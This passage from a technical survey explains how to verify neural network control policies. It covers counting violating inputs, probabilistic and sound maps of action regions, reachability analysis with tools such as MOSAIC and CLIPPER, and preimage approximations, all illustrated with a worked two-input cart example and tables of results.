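A precision limit sets the smallest box width, which caps the number of boxes that can fit in the region, whatever the network. Network size still affects the running time by changing the computation needed for each box, the looseness of the bounds and the area of the boundary between actions.

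### Measuring a region

Finding one state where the policy takes action a proves that the action occurs in the box, but not how much of the box the action region fills. A map gives lower and upper bounds on this share, as in the last column of the table. The bounds are certain, but each halving of the gap between them takes the full running time of another halving of the boxes.

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) proves that exactly counting the inputs that violate a requirement is #P-complete when the inputs are restricted to finitely many values. #P contains the counting versions of NP problems, such as finding how many assignments satisfy a 3-SAT formula. Even an approximate count is hard to guarantee, because any estimate within a fixed factor of the true count would show whether that count is zero, and so whether any input violates the requirement.

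The exact method uses a verifier to check whether each box contains a violation and whether it contains a state without one. If it contains both, the method halves the box. For three networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs, this took between 196 and 234 minutes. With five or ten inputs, it had not finished after 24 hours.

CountingProVe is faster, but its results are not certain. It samples violations, cuts the box so that about half of them lie on each side, keeps one side at random, and repeats this until an exact count is quick. It then scales the count up to the whole box and reduces it slightly as a safety factor. The lowest result of 350 repetitions gives a lower limit on the violating share, and repeating the procedure for the states without violations gives an upper limit. Each limit is correct with a probability of at least 99%, and both are correct with a probability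 of at least 98.4%.

For one network with ten inputs, CountingProVe put the share of the input space that violates the property between 74.25% and 77.23% after five hours. Plain random sampling would have been more precise. By Hoeffding's inequality, a million random states are enough to estimate the share to within 0.17 percentage points with 99% confidence, regardless of the number of dimensions, and running a small network on them takes about a second. CountingProVe may still be useful when violations are so rare that random sampling seldom finds them, but neither method produces a map of the regions where they occur.

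A controller could spend most of its time in a small violating region, so the violating share is not in general an upper bound on the probability of failure. Corsi and colleagues call it one, and in their cart-pole example the violations do lie in rarely visited states. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a probability distribution over the inputs and computes guaranteed bounds on the probability of a safe output. It uses samples to locate the safety boundary and guide the splits.

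### Maps with statistical guarantees

Sampling can also replace the bounds inside the search. ε-ProVe, the method in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, runs the network on 3,500 random states from each box. It classifies the box as safe or unsafe if the output has the same sign at all of them, and splits the box otherwise.

If more than 0.5% of a box violates the requirement, the chance that none of the 3,500 sampled states is a violation is below 0.995^3500, or about 2 in 100 million. Even with 10,000 accepted boxes, the chance that any of them has a violating share above 0.5% stays below 0.1%. The sample size doesn't depend on the number of inputs or the size of the network. On the two-input networks that took the exact method over three hours, ε-ProVe finished in 0.4 seconds or less. For one of them, it found safe boxes covering 78.5%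 of the input space, compared with an exact safe share of 79.1%.

The method runs this fast because it takes too few samples for a second guarantee, on how much of the safe region the boxes cover, to apply. That guarantee requires the tolerated error to be smaller than the volume of the smallest box. After 18 halvings, that volume is about 0.0004% of the whole, so each box would need about 4 million samples instead of the 3,500 used in the experiments. With fewer samples, the method can label a box unsafe even though it contains a small safe region.

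Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, aim for fewer boxes. Their RF-ProVe trains many shallow decision trees on 20,000 labelled states and collects the boxes in which every sampled state has the desired output. It tests each box on about 1,400 states and discards it if a single one fails. They compared it with ε-ProVe and with PREMAP, a method with sound bounds:

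| Task | Method | Boxes | Share of the region covered | Error in the boxes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0% | 32 s |
| Cart-pole | ε-ProVe | 72 | 76.5% | 0.27% | 2 s |
| Cart-pole | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s |
| Dubins Rejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubins Rejoin | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubins Rejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

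On Dubins Rejoin, an aerospace control task, only RF-ProVe reached the 90% target. Its 99.9% confidence applies to each box separately, so a run that tests thousands of boxes could accept a few bad ones. On cart-pole, the sound method reached the 75% target in about half a minute, although the test covered only part of the state space. For a controller with so few inputs, there is little reason to give up the proof at that level of coverage.

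### Choosing the precision limit

A short pilot run can show how fine a map is affordable:

1. Divide each state variable by its full range, or by the smallest difference that matters in practice, so that one limit suits them all.
2. Run the search with a coarse limit, then halve the limit two or three times, each time continuing from the undecided boxes. Record the number of undecided boxes, their share of the volume and the time for each halving.
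3. Compare the last two counts. If the number of undecided boxes grew by a factor of about 2^(d−1), the scaling estimate applies. If it grew by nearly 2^d, the undecided share is hardly shrinking, and tighter bounds may help more than smaller boxes, unless the cause is a tie over a whole region.
4. Predict the next halvings. Each one halves the undecided share and multiplies the time by the growth factor just measured.
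5. Choose the coarsest limit that meets the target. A limit finer than the sensors can resolve is rarely worthwhile. In their robot navigation task, Corsi and colleagues set ε to the precision of the robot's laser scanner.

For the two-input policy, a pilot run down to boxes of width 0.0625 leaves 4.9% of the square undecided, and its last halving adds 130 boxes to the total. Getting below 1% takes three more halvings, which should add 260, 520 and 1,040 boxes and bring the total to 2,041. The full search bounds exactly that many boxes and leaves 400 undecided, which cover 0.6% of the square.

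The same calculation for four variables can rule out a target before the search starts. Suppose a pilot run leaves 40% of the volume undecided and its last halving takes one minute. Three more halvings would reduce the undecided share to 5% and take 8 + 64 + 512 minutes, or almost ten hours. Another three would reduce it to 0.6% but take about 208 days.

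## From action regions to the states the controller can reach

A map of action regions covers one decision at a time. To find out whether a controller can steer its system into a dangerous state, the analysis has to follow a set of states through many decisions. At each step, the program divides the current boxes by action, computes where each piece goes, and encloses the results in new boxes for the next step. The boxes for a given step contain the reachable set, which is every state the system can be in after that many steps from the given starting states.

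### One step in numbers

The two-input policy needs dynamics before it can go anywhere. Suppose that x1 is the position of a cart and x2 is its speed. In each step, the position changes by 0.2 times the speed, Right adds 0.05 to the speed, and Left subtracts 0.1:

new x1 = x1 + 0.2·x2

new x2 = x2 + 0.05 for Right, or x2 − 0.1 for Left

The cart starts with x1 between 0.6 and 0.7 and x2 between 0.2 and 0.5. Both ReLUs are on throughout this box, so the margin for Left is exactly 0.75 − 2·x2 and the policy switches actions at x2 = 0.375. With a precision limit of 0.1, the search cuts the box at x2 = 0.35 and again at 0.425. It proves that the policy takes Right below 0.35 and Left above 0.425, and leaves the strip between them undecided.

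Interval arithmetic then computes a new box for each piece, just as interval bound propagation passes limits through a layer. For the Right piece, the new position ranges from 0.6 + 0.2·0.2 = 0.64 to 0.7 + 0.2·0.35 = 0.77.

| Old x2 | Action followed | New x1 | New x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.35 | Right | 0.64 to 0.77 | 0.25 to 0.4 |
| 0.35 to 0.425 (undecided) | Right | 0.67 to 0.785 | 0.4 to 0.475 |
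| 0.35 to 0.425 (undecided) | Left | 0.67 to 0.785 | 0.25 to 0.325 |
| 0.425 to 0.5 | Left | 0.685 to 0.8 | 0.325 to 0.4 |

Real dynamics are rarely this simple. Cart-pole's equations, for example, contain sines and cosines of the pole's angle. Bacci and Parker describe the interval step as computing where the corners of the box go, which is enough only if each new variable steadily rises or steadily falls as each old one increases. The cosine rises and then falls around zero. It is 0.995 at −0.1 and 0.1 radians but reaches 1 between them. A proper interval arithmetic library, like the one they used, accounts for such peaks inside the box.

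### Following every action an undecided box may contain

The undecided strip appears twice in the table because the program has to push it forward under both actions. The state (0.65, 0.37) lies in this strip. The policy takes Right there, and the cart moves to (0.724, 0.42). Neither of the boxes from decided pieces contains this new state, since their speeds stop at 0.4. A program that followed only the decided pieces would wrongly conclude that the speed is at most 0.4 after one step.

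Following every action that the bounds have not ruled out is always sound, because the true action is among them, but it includes some states that the controller cannot reach. The highest speed after one step is 0.425 under the true policy and 0.475 when computed from the boxes. The difference of 0.05 is the distance from the boundary at 0.375 to the top of the strip, so a finer precision limit reduces it.

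The analysis includes more unreachable states when a box is undecided only because the bounds are loose. If the policy took Right throughout the strip, the whole Left successor would consist of states that the cart can't reach from there, and the program would keep following them at every later step. Loose bounds are therefore a bigger problem here than in a map, where they only leave a box unlabelled.

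Sometimes a region of states can be proved safe without analyzing the network. Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on an emergency braking system whose state is the distance to a stopped obstacle and the car's speed. An earlier method had divided the states into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 of them unsettled. To settle some of these, they assume the network always commands zero braking, its worst possible output. Drag still slows the car, so if it would stop in time even without braking, the cell is safe whatever the network does. This check takes microseconds per cell.

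### Why boxes multiply and widen

In the cart example, one box became four after a single step. With the same precision limit, the second step turns these four into eleven. Two of the four boxes cross the boundary at x2 = 0.375, and the search cuts the two together into one decided piece and four undecided ones. Each decided box or piece has one successor, and each undecided piece has two. If the number of boxes grows by a factor of b at every step, one box becomes b^k boxes after k steps.

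The boxes also include states the cart cannot reach. The exact successor of the Right piece is a slanted parallelogram, because faster carts move further, and the box around it is 30% larger. Together, the four boxes cover an area of 0.0315, but the states the cart can reach cover only about 0.021.

This second kind of growth, which engineers call the wrapping effect, is worst when the dynamics rotate the set. Suppose a system rotates every state 45 degrees around the origin at each step. After one step, an upright square of states stands on one corner, and the smallest upright box around it has sides √2 times as long. The next step rotates the whole box, including the corners the system never reaches. After eight steps, the true square is back where it started, but the sides of the computed box are 16 times as long.

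The two kinds of growth interact, because a box that is too wide crosses more boundaries between actions and the search has to cut it more often. Cutting it reduces the excess width but adds boxes. Enclosing all the successors in one box keeps the number of boxes from multiplying, and in the cart example this adds only 14% to the area covered by the four separate boxes. But each merge discards information about which speeds go with which positions.

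### MOSAIC and the probability of failure

Bacci and Parker built this procedure into a program called MOSAIC, which bounds the probability that a controller fails within a given number of steps. They assumed that the hardware is faulty and has a 0.2 probability of carrying out each action the controller picks twice within the same step.

MOSAIC stores the boxes and the moves between them as a Markov decision process, a model with finitely many states in which each step is a choice followed by a random move, with known probabilities for each choice. The states are the boxes, and the choices are the pieces into which the search cuts a box, rather than the controller's actions, because the true state could be in any of them. Each piece has two successors, one for executing its action once (probability 0.8) and one for executing it twice (probability 0.2).

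The bound on the probability of failure within k steps then follows from these rules:

- If the box contains any failure state, the bound is 1.
- Otherwise, if k = 0, the bound is 0.
- Otherwise, compute for each piece the average of its successors' bounds for k − 1 steps, weighted by their probabilities, and take the largest of these averages.

The bound uses the largest average over all the pieces, so the true probability from any starting state in the box is never higher than the bound.

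In the cart example, suppose that a speed above 0.45 counts as a failure once the cart is beyond position 0.7. From (0.65, 0.37), executing Right once leads to a speed of 0.42, which is allowed, but executing it twice leads to 0.47, which is a failure. The true probability of failing within one step is therefore 0.2 from this state, and it is no higher from any other state in the starting box. The computed bound depends on what the program does with the undecided strip:

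| Treatment of the undecided strip | Bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| Left out | 0 |
| Both actions followed, precision limit 0.1 | 1 |
| Both actions followed, precision limit 0.05 | 0.2 |

With the coarser limit, even a single execution of Right moves part of the strip past 0.45, so the program counts failure as certain. With the finer limit, the strip ends at 0.3875, so only a double execution can cause a failure, and the bound equals the true value.

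The published pseudocode corresponds to the first row. For each action, it runs the extraction search and then loops over the boxes where the search proved the policy takes that action. It never pushes an undecided box forward, because the extraction search doesn't return any.

The proof that the bounds are correct assumes that the pieces cover the whole box, and for each true state it selects the piece that contains it. A state in a discarded strip has no such piece, so the proof does not apply to it. This is simple to fix because the model already allows choices. If each undecided piece gets one choice for every action that remains possible, the maximum includes the true action and the proof holds. Anyone who relies on MOSAIC's numbers should check that the program adds these choices.

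### What seven steps took

Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on cart-pole and on a pendulum that the controller has to keep upright. Each controller was a network with three layers of 64 ReLUs, and they analysed both tasks for up to seven steps on a four-core computer. The pendulum model had about 160,000 states and took roughly 50 minutes to analyse, while the cart-pole model had about 75,000 states and took about 30 minutes. The pendulum has only two state variables and cart-pole has four, so the number of variables alone doesn't determine the size of the model.

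MOSAIC then refines the result by splitting the starting boxes whose failure bounds are too high and rebuilding the model from the smaller boxes. After 50 refinements, the pendulum's model had about 225,000 states. Many of the bounds were lower, and more of the starting region had a bound of zero, which proves that the controller cannot fail from there within seven steps. Because MOSAIC computes no lower bounds, a high bound can mean either that the controller is dangerous or that the boxes are too wide.

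If cart-pole ran at its standard rate of 50 steps per second, seven steps cover 0.14 seconds. Covering more steps would be difficult. The pendulum's model reaches 160,000 states in seven steps, so if it starts from a single box, the number of boxes grows about 5.5-fold per step. Another seven steps at that rate would multiply the number by 160,000 again.

Boxes still have an advantage over treating states one by one. Bacci compared the size of MOSAIC's model with a list of every state the system could reach, rounded to three decimal places. Bacci stopped the comparison at six steps because listing the states for longer horizons took more than five hours. Such a list also can't be used to prove anything about the states between the rounded values.

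### Looking up regions already analysed

MOSAIC stores the boxes it has already analysed in an R*-tree, which groups nearby boxes under a larger enclosing box, then groups those larger boxes in the same way. To find what overlaps a new box, the program starts with the largest groups and skips every group whose outer box doesn't touch the new one, so it compares the new box with only a few of the stored boxes. The R*-tree is a variant of an older index, the R-tree, that limits how much the groups overlap, which makes adding a box slower but searching faster. Many other indexes for intervals work poorly with more than three variables, which would rule them out for cart-pole.

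In the cart example, the successors of the Left and Right pieces overlap where x1 is between 0.685 and 0.77. If the program has already determined what the policy does in the Right piece's successor, it can reuse those results for the overlap and analyse only the strip where x1 runs from 0.77 to 0.8, about a quarter of the Left piece's successor.

This kind of reuse doesn't loosen the result, because what the policy does in a region doesn't depend on how the system got there. Reuse only saves work in analyzing the network, and the program still has to follow every piece of the new box through the dynamics.

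### Proofs without a time limit

Most controllers run for far longer than seven steps. Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, prove that a controller stays safe however long it runs. Their method computes the sets of states for step 1, step 2 and so on, and stops successfully at step k if two conditions hold:

- None of the sets contains a bad state.
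- Every state in the set for step k already lies in the set for an earlier step.

The second condition means that the system can never leave the sets up to step k − 1. If the system is in one of these sets, its next state lies in the set for the following step, which these sets already cover. The method may also fail to reach an answer, either because a set grows until it includes a bad state or because new states keep appearing.

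Bacci and colleagues use template polyhedra to limit the excess that boxes create. A template is a fixed list of directions, and the polyhedron extends as far as the set does in each one. The four directions x1, −x1, x2 and −x2 give a box. Adding the four diagonals gives an octagon, which would fit the rotating square exactly at every step, because a square standing on its corner has sides along the diagonals.

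They also don't extract a map of the policy first. Instead, they put the network and the dynamics into the same optimisation problem. For each polyhedron, each action a and each direction, a solver finds the new state that lies furthest in that direction, subject to these constraints:

1. The old state lies in the polyhedron.
2. The network scores a at least as high as every other action at the old state.
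3. The new state follows from the old one under action a, plus any disturbance.

The problem is a mixed-integer linear program with one variable for each ReLU, which is 0 if the ReLU is off and 1 if it is on. With two actions and eight directions, the solver handles 16 such problems for each polyhedron, or more if the dynamics have several cases, such as a ball that is falling or bouncing.

In the cart example, this would give the exact ranges of new speeds, 0.25 to 0.425 under Right and 0.275 to 0.4 under Left. There is no undecided strip, because the solver represents the boundary between the actions exactly. A state where the two actions tie satisfies the constraints for both, so the method considers both actions there.

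### Choosing what to keep track of

The choice of directions can determine whether a proof succeeds. In adaptive cruise control, a car follows another that drives at a constant 28 metres per second, and the controller chooses between speeding up and slowing down. Boxes record each car's position separately and lose the distance between them, so the computed sets soon include a crash. Octagons keep the distance, but they also keep the positions, which grow forever, so every step adds new states and the method never finishes. Bacci and colleagues proved most of the controllers safe with a template that records the distance and the difference in speed but ignores the absolute positions.

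The table gives their results, with a limit of 300 seconds per policy. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs each for the bouncing ball and 64 each for the other tasks.

| Task | Template | Policies proved safe | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | box | 11 of 11 | 40 s |
| Adaptive cruise control | custom | 20 of 22 | 171 s |
| Adaptive cruise control, noisy sensors | custom | 5 of 22 | 124 s |
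| Cart-pole, time step 0.001 s | custom | 4 of 6 | 67 s |
| Cart-pole, time step 0.02 s | custom | 3 of 6 | 174 s |

The method cannot prove that a controller is unsafe, so some of the 17 cruise controllers it did not verify in the third row may be safe but too hard to verify in 300 seconds. The result is therefore weaker than Bacci and colleagues' conclusion that few of them remain safe when the sensors are slightly wrong. The cart-pole proofs show that the pole never tilts too far, but Bacci and colleagues removed the task's usual limits on the cart's position, so a controller that lets the cart drift off the end of the track would still pass.

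They also tried an approach closer to extracting a map. From the network alone, they computed the ranges of the observed variables in which each action can occur, then restricted the dynamics so that an action could apply only within its ranges. This failed for every policy because either the computed sets included bad states or the analysis ran out of time.

The two-input policy shows how imprecise such ranges can be. If each action gets one range per variable, Left's ranges are −0.25 to 1 for x1 and 0.375 to 1 for x2. Right's ranges cover the whole square, because the policy takes Right somewhere along every edge. The analysis would then have to allow Right at every state in the cart's starting box, including those with a speed of 0.5, and the highest speed after one step would be 0.55 instead of 0.425. The failure is therefore evidence against summarising each action by a few ranges. We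 can infer little from it about maps made of many small boxes, which Bacci and colleagues did not include in this comparison.

### Policies that choose at random

Some policies output a probability for each action and sample an action from those probabilities. Assuming that such a policy always takes its most likely action can reverse the result of an analysis. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, tested a policy for a game in which the player climbs a wall while objects fall. The probability of ever being hit was 0 under this assumption, but 1 for the actual policy.

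Bacci and Parker extended their method to random policies in 2022. They use an interval Markov decision process, where each move has a range of possible probabilities instead of a single value. The ranges come from the network. If action a scores at most u_a in a piece and every other action b scores at least l_b, then the softmax function gives

highest probability of a = e^(u_a) / (e^(u_a) + Σ e^(l_b))

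Swapping the upper and lower limits gives the lowest probability. The program computes the bound on failure using the least favourable probabilities within these ranges.

If the two-input policy sampled its action at random, it would take Left with a probability between 41% and 56% across the cart's starting box. If the probability may vary by at most 10 percentage points within a piece, a single cut at x2 = 0.35 is enough, because the probability then varies by about 7.5 points in each half. No undecided strip remains at the boundary, because the probabilities change gradually there instead of jumping from 0 to 1.

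Bounding each score separately, as Bacci and Parker do, gives wider probability ranges than necessary. In the lower half of the starting box, these separate bounds put the probability of Left at 39% to 51%. Bounding the margin instead gives the exact range, 41% to 49%, so the analysis would need fewer cuts to meet the same threshold.

Their networks had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 ReLUs, and they tried boxes, octagons and custom templates. They also tested a shortcut they call a containment check. If a new set of states lies entirely inside one the program has already visited, the program replaces it with the older, larger set. The table shows some of the results.

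| Task | Steps | Shape | Threshold | Containment check | States in the model | Bound on failure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 20 | box | 0.1 | yes | 7,796 | 63% | 30 min |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | box | 0.1 | no | 23,337 | 0.6% | 91 min |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | octagon | 0.1 | yes | 6,273 | 0% | 33 min |
| Cruise control | 7 | octagon | 0.5 | yes | 3,063 | 12% | 30 min |
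| Cruise control | 7 | octagon | 0.33 | yes | 6,394 | 7.8% | 60 min |
| Cruise control | 7 | octagon | 0.33 | no | 16,899 | 3.1% | 152 min |
| Pendulum | 6 | box | 0.5 | yes | 14,726 | 5.7% | 71 min |
| Pendulum | 6 | box | 0.5 | no | 16,695 | 5.7% | 69 min |

For the bouncing ball, the containment check raised the bound from 0.6% to 63% when the sets were boxes. The older set can include states much closer to failure than those in the set it replaces, and these states carry over into every later step. Looking up the policy's actions in an R*-tree doesn't have this drawback, because it leaves the set unchanged. With octagons, the program proved that the ball never stops bouncing within 20 steps, even with the check.

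The custom templates for cruise control had slopes chosen to match the policy's decision boundaries. With the containment check and a threshold of 0.33, they gave a bound of 47%, compared with 7.8% for octagons. Bacci and Parker suspect that these templates group large areas of the state space into sets that eventually overlap the unsafe states. Templates that fit the policy's decision boundaries may therefore be poor for tracking the states the system can reach.

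Most of the horizons in the table are the longest that the methods could analyse within three hours. Gross and Spieker object that all three methods scale poorly to networks with many layers and neurons. Their alternative only runs the policy at each reachable state, so network size hardly matters. But it needs a system with discrete states, such as positions on a grid. For a small grid world with two moving obstacles, the analysis covered 15,625 states and took 22 minutes. A cart with a continuous position and speed has infinitely many states, so this approach cannot give a guarantee for it.

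### Splitting at later steps

CLIPPER, the 2026 verifier by Akinwande and colleagues, reduces the wrapping effect by analyzing all the steps together. It first computes a box for each step, as in the cart example. If these boxes are too wide to prove safety, it combines the network and the dynamics from every step into one calculation and bounds the final state by linear functions of the starting state. In the system that rotates states by 45 degrees, eight rotations return every state to where it began, so these bounds would be exact. Curved dynamics also need linear upper and lower bounds, which serve the same purpose as the triangles around unstable ReLUs.

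The search can then split the set of states at any step, not just at the start. If the set is small at first but wide by step 15, CLIPPER can split it there, recompute the boxes for the remaining steps from each half, and compute tighter bounds on the dynamics. Splitting the starting box would narrow the set at step 15 only indirectly.

Akinwande and colleagues measured the effect on two systems, a simple car model and a rotating rigid body. They compared the volume of the final set when the search could split only at the start with the volume when it could split at any step, with splitting stopped at 96 subproblems in both cases.

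| System | Where the search splits | Final volume | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | start only | 7.39 × 10⁻⁶ | 86.1 s |
| Car | any step | 5.40 × 10⁻⁶ | 107.9 s |
| Rigid body | start only | 4.53 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,272 s |
| Rigid body | any step | 2.71 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,619 s |

Splitting at later steps made the final sets 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller but took 25% and 15% more time. The comparison fixes the number of subproblems but not the time, so part of the gain might disappear if splitting at the start were given the extra time to make more cuts.

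CLIPPER also solved 10 of the 12 test problems for neural network controllers from ARCH-COMP 2025, a competition for verification tools. In six of these, it proved that the controller meets its specification. In the other four, the specification is false, and CLIPPER only computed the sets of reachable states. The next best tool, CORA, solved eight. Neither CLIPPER nor any other tool solved the last two problems, a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a spacecraft docking task. All the results are for discrete-time versions of the systems, although the original problems are in continuous time.

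CLIPPER still outputs a box for each step, which makes it less accurate when the set rotates. CORA uses zonotopes, symmetric shapes whose sides can slant, and it produced the smallest final set on six problems, compared with two for CLIPPER. On the car model, where the set turns with the car's heading, CORA took 13.3 seconds and CLIPPER took 79.1. Of the two tools, only CLIPPER solved the two large problems, which have 6 and 12 state variables.

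CLIPPER can also split on ReLUs, but its splitting rule never led it to do so on these 12 problems. The car's controller has 500 ReLUs, and only seven were unstable in the first pass. Most of the looseness in the bounds came from the dynamics, so tighter bounds on the network would have helped little.

This may not hold for controllers that pick from a short list of actions. The controllers in these tests output a continuous force or torque, which changes gradually with the state. In the cart example, by contrast, the change in speed jumps from 0.05 to −0.1 at the boundary between Right and Left. Any pair of linear limits over a box that crosses this boundary must allow for both values, however narrow the box is. A version of CLIPPER for controllers with a short list of actions would therefore still need to cut the set by action at each step, or follow both actions wherever the boundary crosses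 the set.

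## Other ways to describe the action regions

Boxes only approach a slanted boundary, whereas two inequalities describe the Left region of the two-input policy exactly:

x2 > 0.375 and x1 + x2 > 0.75

The second inequality describes the slanted part of the boundary. Boxes also become impractical with many inputs, and a list of thousands of boxes is of little use to an engineer who wants a rule short enough to read. The alternatives return polytopes, decision trees or predefined groups of states. Most of the polytopes take their face directions from the network itself, unlike template polyhedra.

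### Listing every linear piece

Inside the polytope of one activation pattern, comparing the scores is a linear problem, so a program can find the exact action regions by listing all these polytopes and comparing the scores in each. It can list them by starting in any polytope and crossing its faces. Along each face, the input to some ReLU is zero, and switching that ReLU on or off usually gives the pattern on the other side. The program stops when no face leads to a new polytope.

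Logemann and Veith (2024), in *Analyzing Exact Output Regions of Reinforcement Learning Policy Neural Networks*, use an algorithm called NN2EQCDT that converts the network into an equivalent decision tree:

1. Turn each first-layer ReLU into a yes-or-no test on the state, such as whether x1 + x2 is positive, and stack these tests into a tree.
2. Before adding a branch, solve a linear program to check whether any allowed state satisfies all the tests on the path. If none does, leave the branch out.
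3. At each remaining leaf, the path fixes which ReLUs are on. Multiply out the weights to write the inputs of the next layer as affine functions of the state, and add these as new tests below the leaf.
4. Repeat for every layer. Each final leaf then holds an affine formula for the network's output.

Logemann and Veith analyse controllers with continuous outputs. For a policy that picks from a list of actions, the last tests in the tree can compare the actions' scores. The tree for the two-input policy first tests whether x1 + x2 is positive. If it isn't, the policy takes Right. Otherwise the tree tests whether x1 − x2 is positive. The last test compares x2 with 0.375 if it is, and x1 + x2 with 0.75 if it isn't. The tree has five leaves and no undecided states.

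The check in step 2 limits the tree to one leaf for each activation pattern that occurs, before the score comparisons. Without it, the number of leaves would double with every ReLU, and the tree for the six-ReLU network of Stargalla and colleagues would have 64 leaves instead of seven. If the cart-pole network came close to the earlier estimate of 1.4 billion regions, solving one linear program per leaf would take 16 days at a millisecond each, and a single path could contain up to 192 tests.

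Trained controllers can be much simpler than this. Logemann and Veith trained one to regulate the voltage in a simulated power grid by adjusting a solar inverter. The controller's exact description had only two regions, and almost all the simulated states fell into the same one. They had restricted the inputs to the range that occurred in the simulation, which may partly explain why there were so few regions. They give no figures on how the tree grows with network size.

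Polytopes with many variables are hard to picture, so the paper also computes the largest box inside each one. The box leaves out a lot when the polytope's sides are slanted. In the paper's example, the box fills a reported 59.4% of a four-sided polytope, but calculating the area from the printed inequalities gives 56%. The largest box inside the two-input policy's Left region runs from 0.375 to 1 in both variables and covers two-thirds of the region.

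### Inner and outer approximations

Preimage methods start from a set of outputs and find the inputs that produce it. If the outputs are those where action a has the best score, the preimage is the action region of a. As with SIVIA's boxes, an inner approximation lies inside this region and an outer approximation contains it. Proving that a car always brakes in a danger zone requires an inner approximation of the braking region that covers the zone, while proving that it never brakes on an open road requires an outer approximation that excludes the road.

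Back-substitution can produce both if the program skips the last step and keeps the bound on the margin as an affine function of the state. Take the quarter of the two-input square where both variables run from 0 to 1. Left's ReLU is always on there, and the triangle for Right's ReLU gives

margin for Left ≤ 1.25 − 0.5·x1 − 1.5·x2

The largest value of this bound over the box is 1.25, so the box search can't prove that the policy takes Left anywhere in the box and has to cut it. But the bound is negative wherever x1 + 3·x2 > 2.5, which proves that the policy takes Left there. This region contains 60% of the Left states in this quarter.

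For the outer approximation, setting the slope of the lower line of Right's ReLU to 0 gives a margin of at least 0.75 − x1 − x2, and setting it to 1 gives at least 0.75 − 2·x2. The policy can take Left only where neither bound is positive. These two conditions reproduce the Left region exactly, apart from the ties on its boundary. This works because the Left region is convex. The Right region isn't, so describing it exactly takes at least two polytopes.

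*PREMAP* (2024) presents the sound method that Marzari and colleagues compared with two sampling methods. It splits the input set and combines the polytopes from each part into a disjoint union. It can split on inputs or on ReLUs, but not both in the same run. The method can add input cuts directly to the polytopes because these cuts are linear conditions, unlike conditions on ReLUs in deeper layers.

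Its successor, PREMAP2, is designed for larger inputs, so it mainly uses ReLU splits. As *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) describes, it always splits the part where the approximation differs most from the true preimage. It can stop at any time with a valid result. The box search can too, as long as it returns the boxes it has not yet processed as undecided.

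INVPROP, another method for ReLU networks, computes only outer approximations of the action regions. It can therefore prove that a policy never takes a given action in some set of states, but if the policy has more than two actions, showing which one it takes there requires further work.

### A rule short enough to read

Dathathri, Gao and Murray (2019), in *Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation*, look for the simplest polytopes that do the job. To find an outer approximation for action a, they work backwards through the network:

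1. Sample states where the policy takes some other action, and record the values these states produce at every layer.
2. At the last layer, find a small union of polytopes that contains every input leading to a but none of the recorded values.
3. Use a verifier to check the containment. If the verifier finds a counterexample, adjust the polytopes and check again.
4. Use this union as the target for the layer before, and repeat until the polytopes are conditions on the state.

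The samples keep the approximation from becoming too large, and the verifier guarantees that it contains every state where the controller takes action a. Applying the same procedure to all the other actions together and taking the complement gives an inner approximation for a.

For a cart-pole network with two hidden layers, computing the approximations took less than five minutes per action. Both outer approximations were unions of two half-spaces, so each inner approximation was a single polytope. The exact regions of the two-input policy have the same forms. Left is a single polytope, and Right is the union of the half-spaces x2 ≤ 0.375 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0.75.

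When Dathathri and colleagues replaced the network with the rule for pushing left, the new controller scored a perfect 200. They conclude that the rule closely matches the network's true region. The score is weak evidence for this, because two controllers can both balance the pole and still disagree at many states. It would be more informative to measure how much of the state space lies in both outer approximations, which is where the rules leave the action undecided.

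The guarantee doesn't depend on the score. Using the two outer approximations, the solver proved in 0.124 seconds that if all four state variables start within 0.1 of zero, the pole's angular velocity stays within 0.5 after one step. With a limit of 0.3, the solver found a counterexample in which the angular velocity reached 0.31.

The running time grows almost linearly with the number of layers but exponentially with their width. The timing experiments used at most 20 ReLUs per layer, while Bacci and Parker's controllers have 64. Dathathri and colleagues recommend checking the network directly if only a few simple properties matter.

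### Scoring input and neuron cuts together

Some methods can split either the inputs or the neurons, whichever helps more. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) does this for networks that replace ReLUs with Bernstein polynomials, which are smooth, adjustable curves. It computes inner and outer approximations in the same run.

It encloses each curve between two parallel lines. The resulting upper and lower bounds on the output are then parallel too, and the gap between them is a constant that splits exactly into one share per neuron:

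share of a neuron = |effect of the neuron on the output| × distance between its two lines

Halving a neuron's input range brings its lines about four times closer together, which removes about three-quarters of that neuron's share. Halving a state variable's range narrows the input ranges of many neurons at once, but narrows each one less. The method estimates both reductions and makes the cut with the larger one.

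If all d inputs contribute equally to every neuron, halving one input removes about 1 − (1 − 1/(2d))² of the whole gap. That is 44% for two inputs, 23% for cart-pole's four and 0.13% for a 784-pixel image. Splitting a neuron is therefore better only if that neuron causes more than 31% of the gap with four inputs, or more than 0.17% with 784. This explains why input splitting suits small controllers and neuron splitting suits image classifiers.

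The method can also restrict several neurons at once to the narrow range where nearly all their values fall. With p neurons, this creates at most 2p + 1 parts instead of 3^p.

Albool and Shoukry tested it on small boxes around test images and chose the target so that about half of each box belonged to it. The table gives averages over three images for some of the networks. The inner ratio is the share of the true set that the inner approximation covers, and the outer ratio is the true set's volume divided by that of the outer approximation. Both would be 100% for an exact result.

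| Images | Hidden layers | Half-width of the box | Inner ratio | Outer ratio | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 2 of 100 | 0.02 | 84.5% | 85.1% | 6.2 s |
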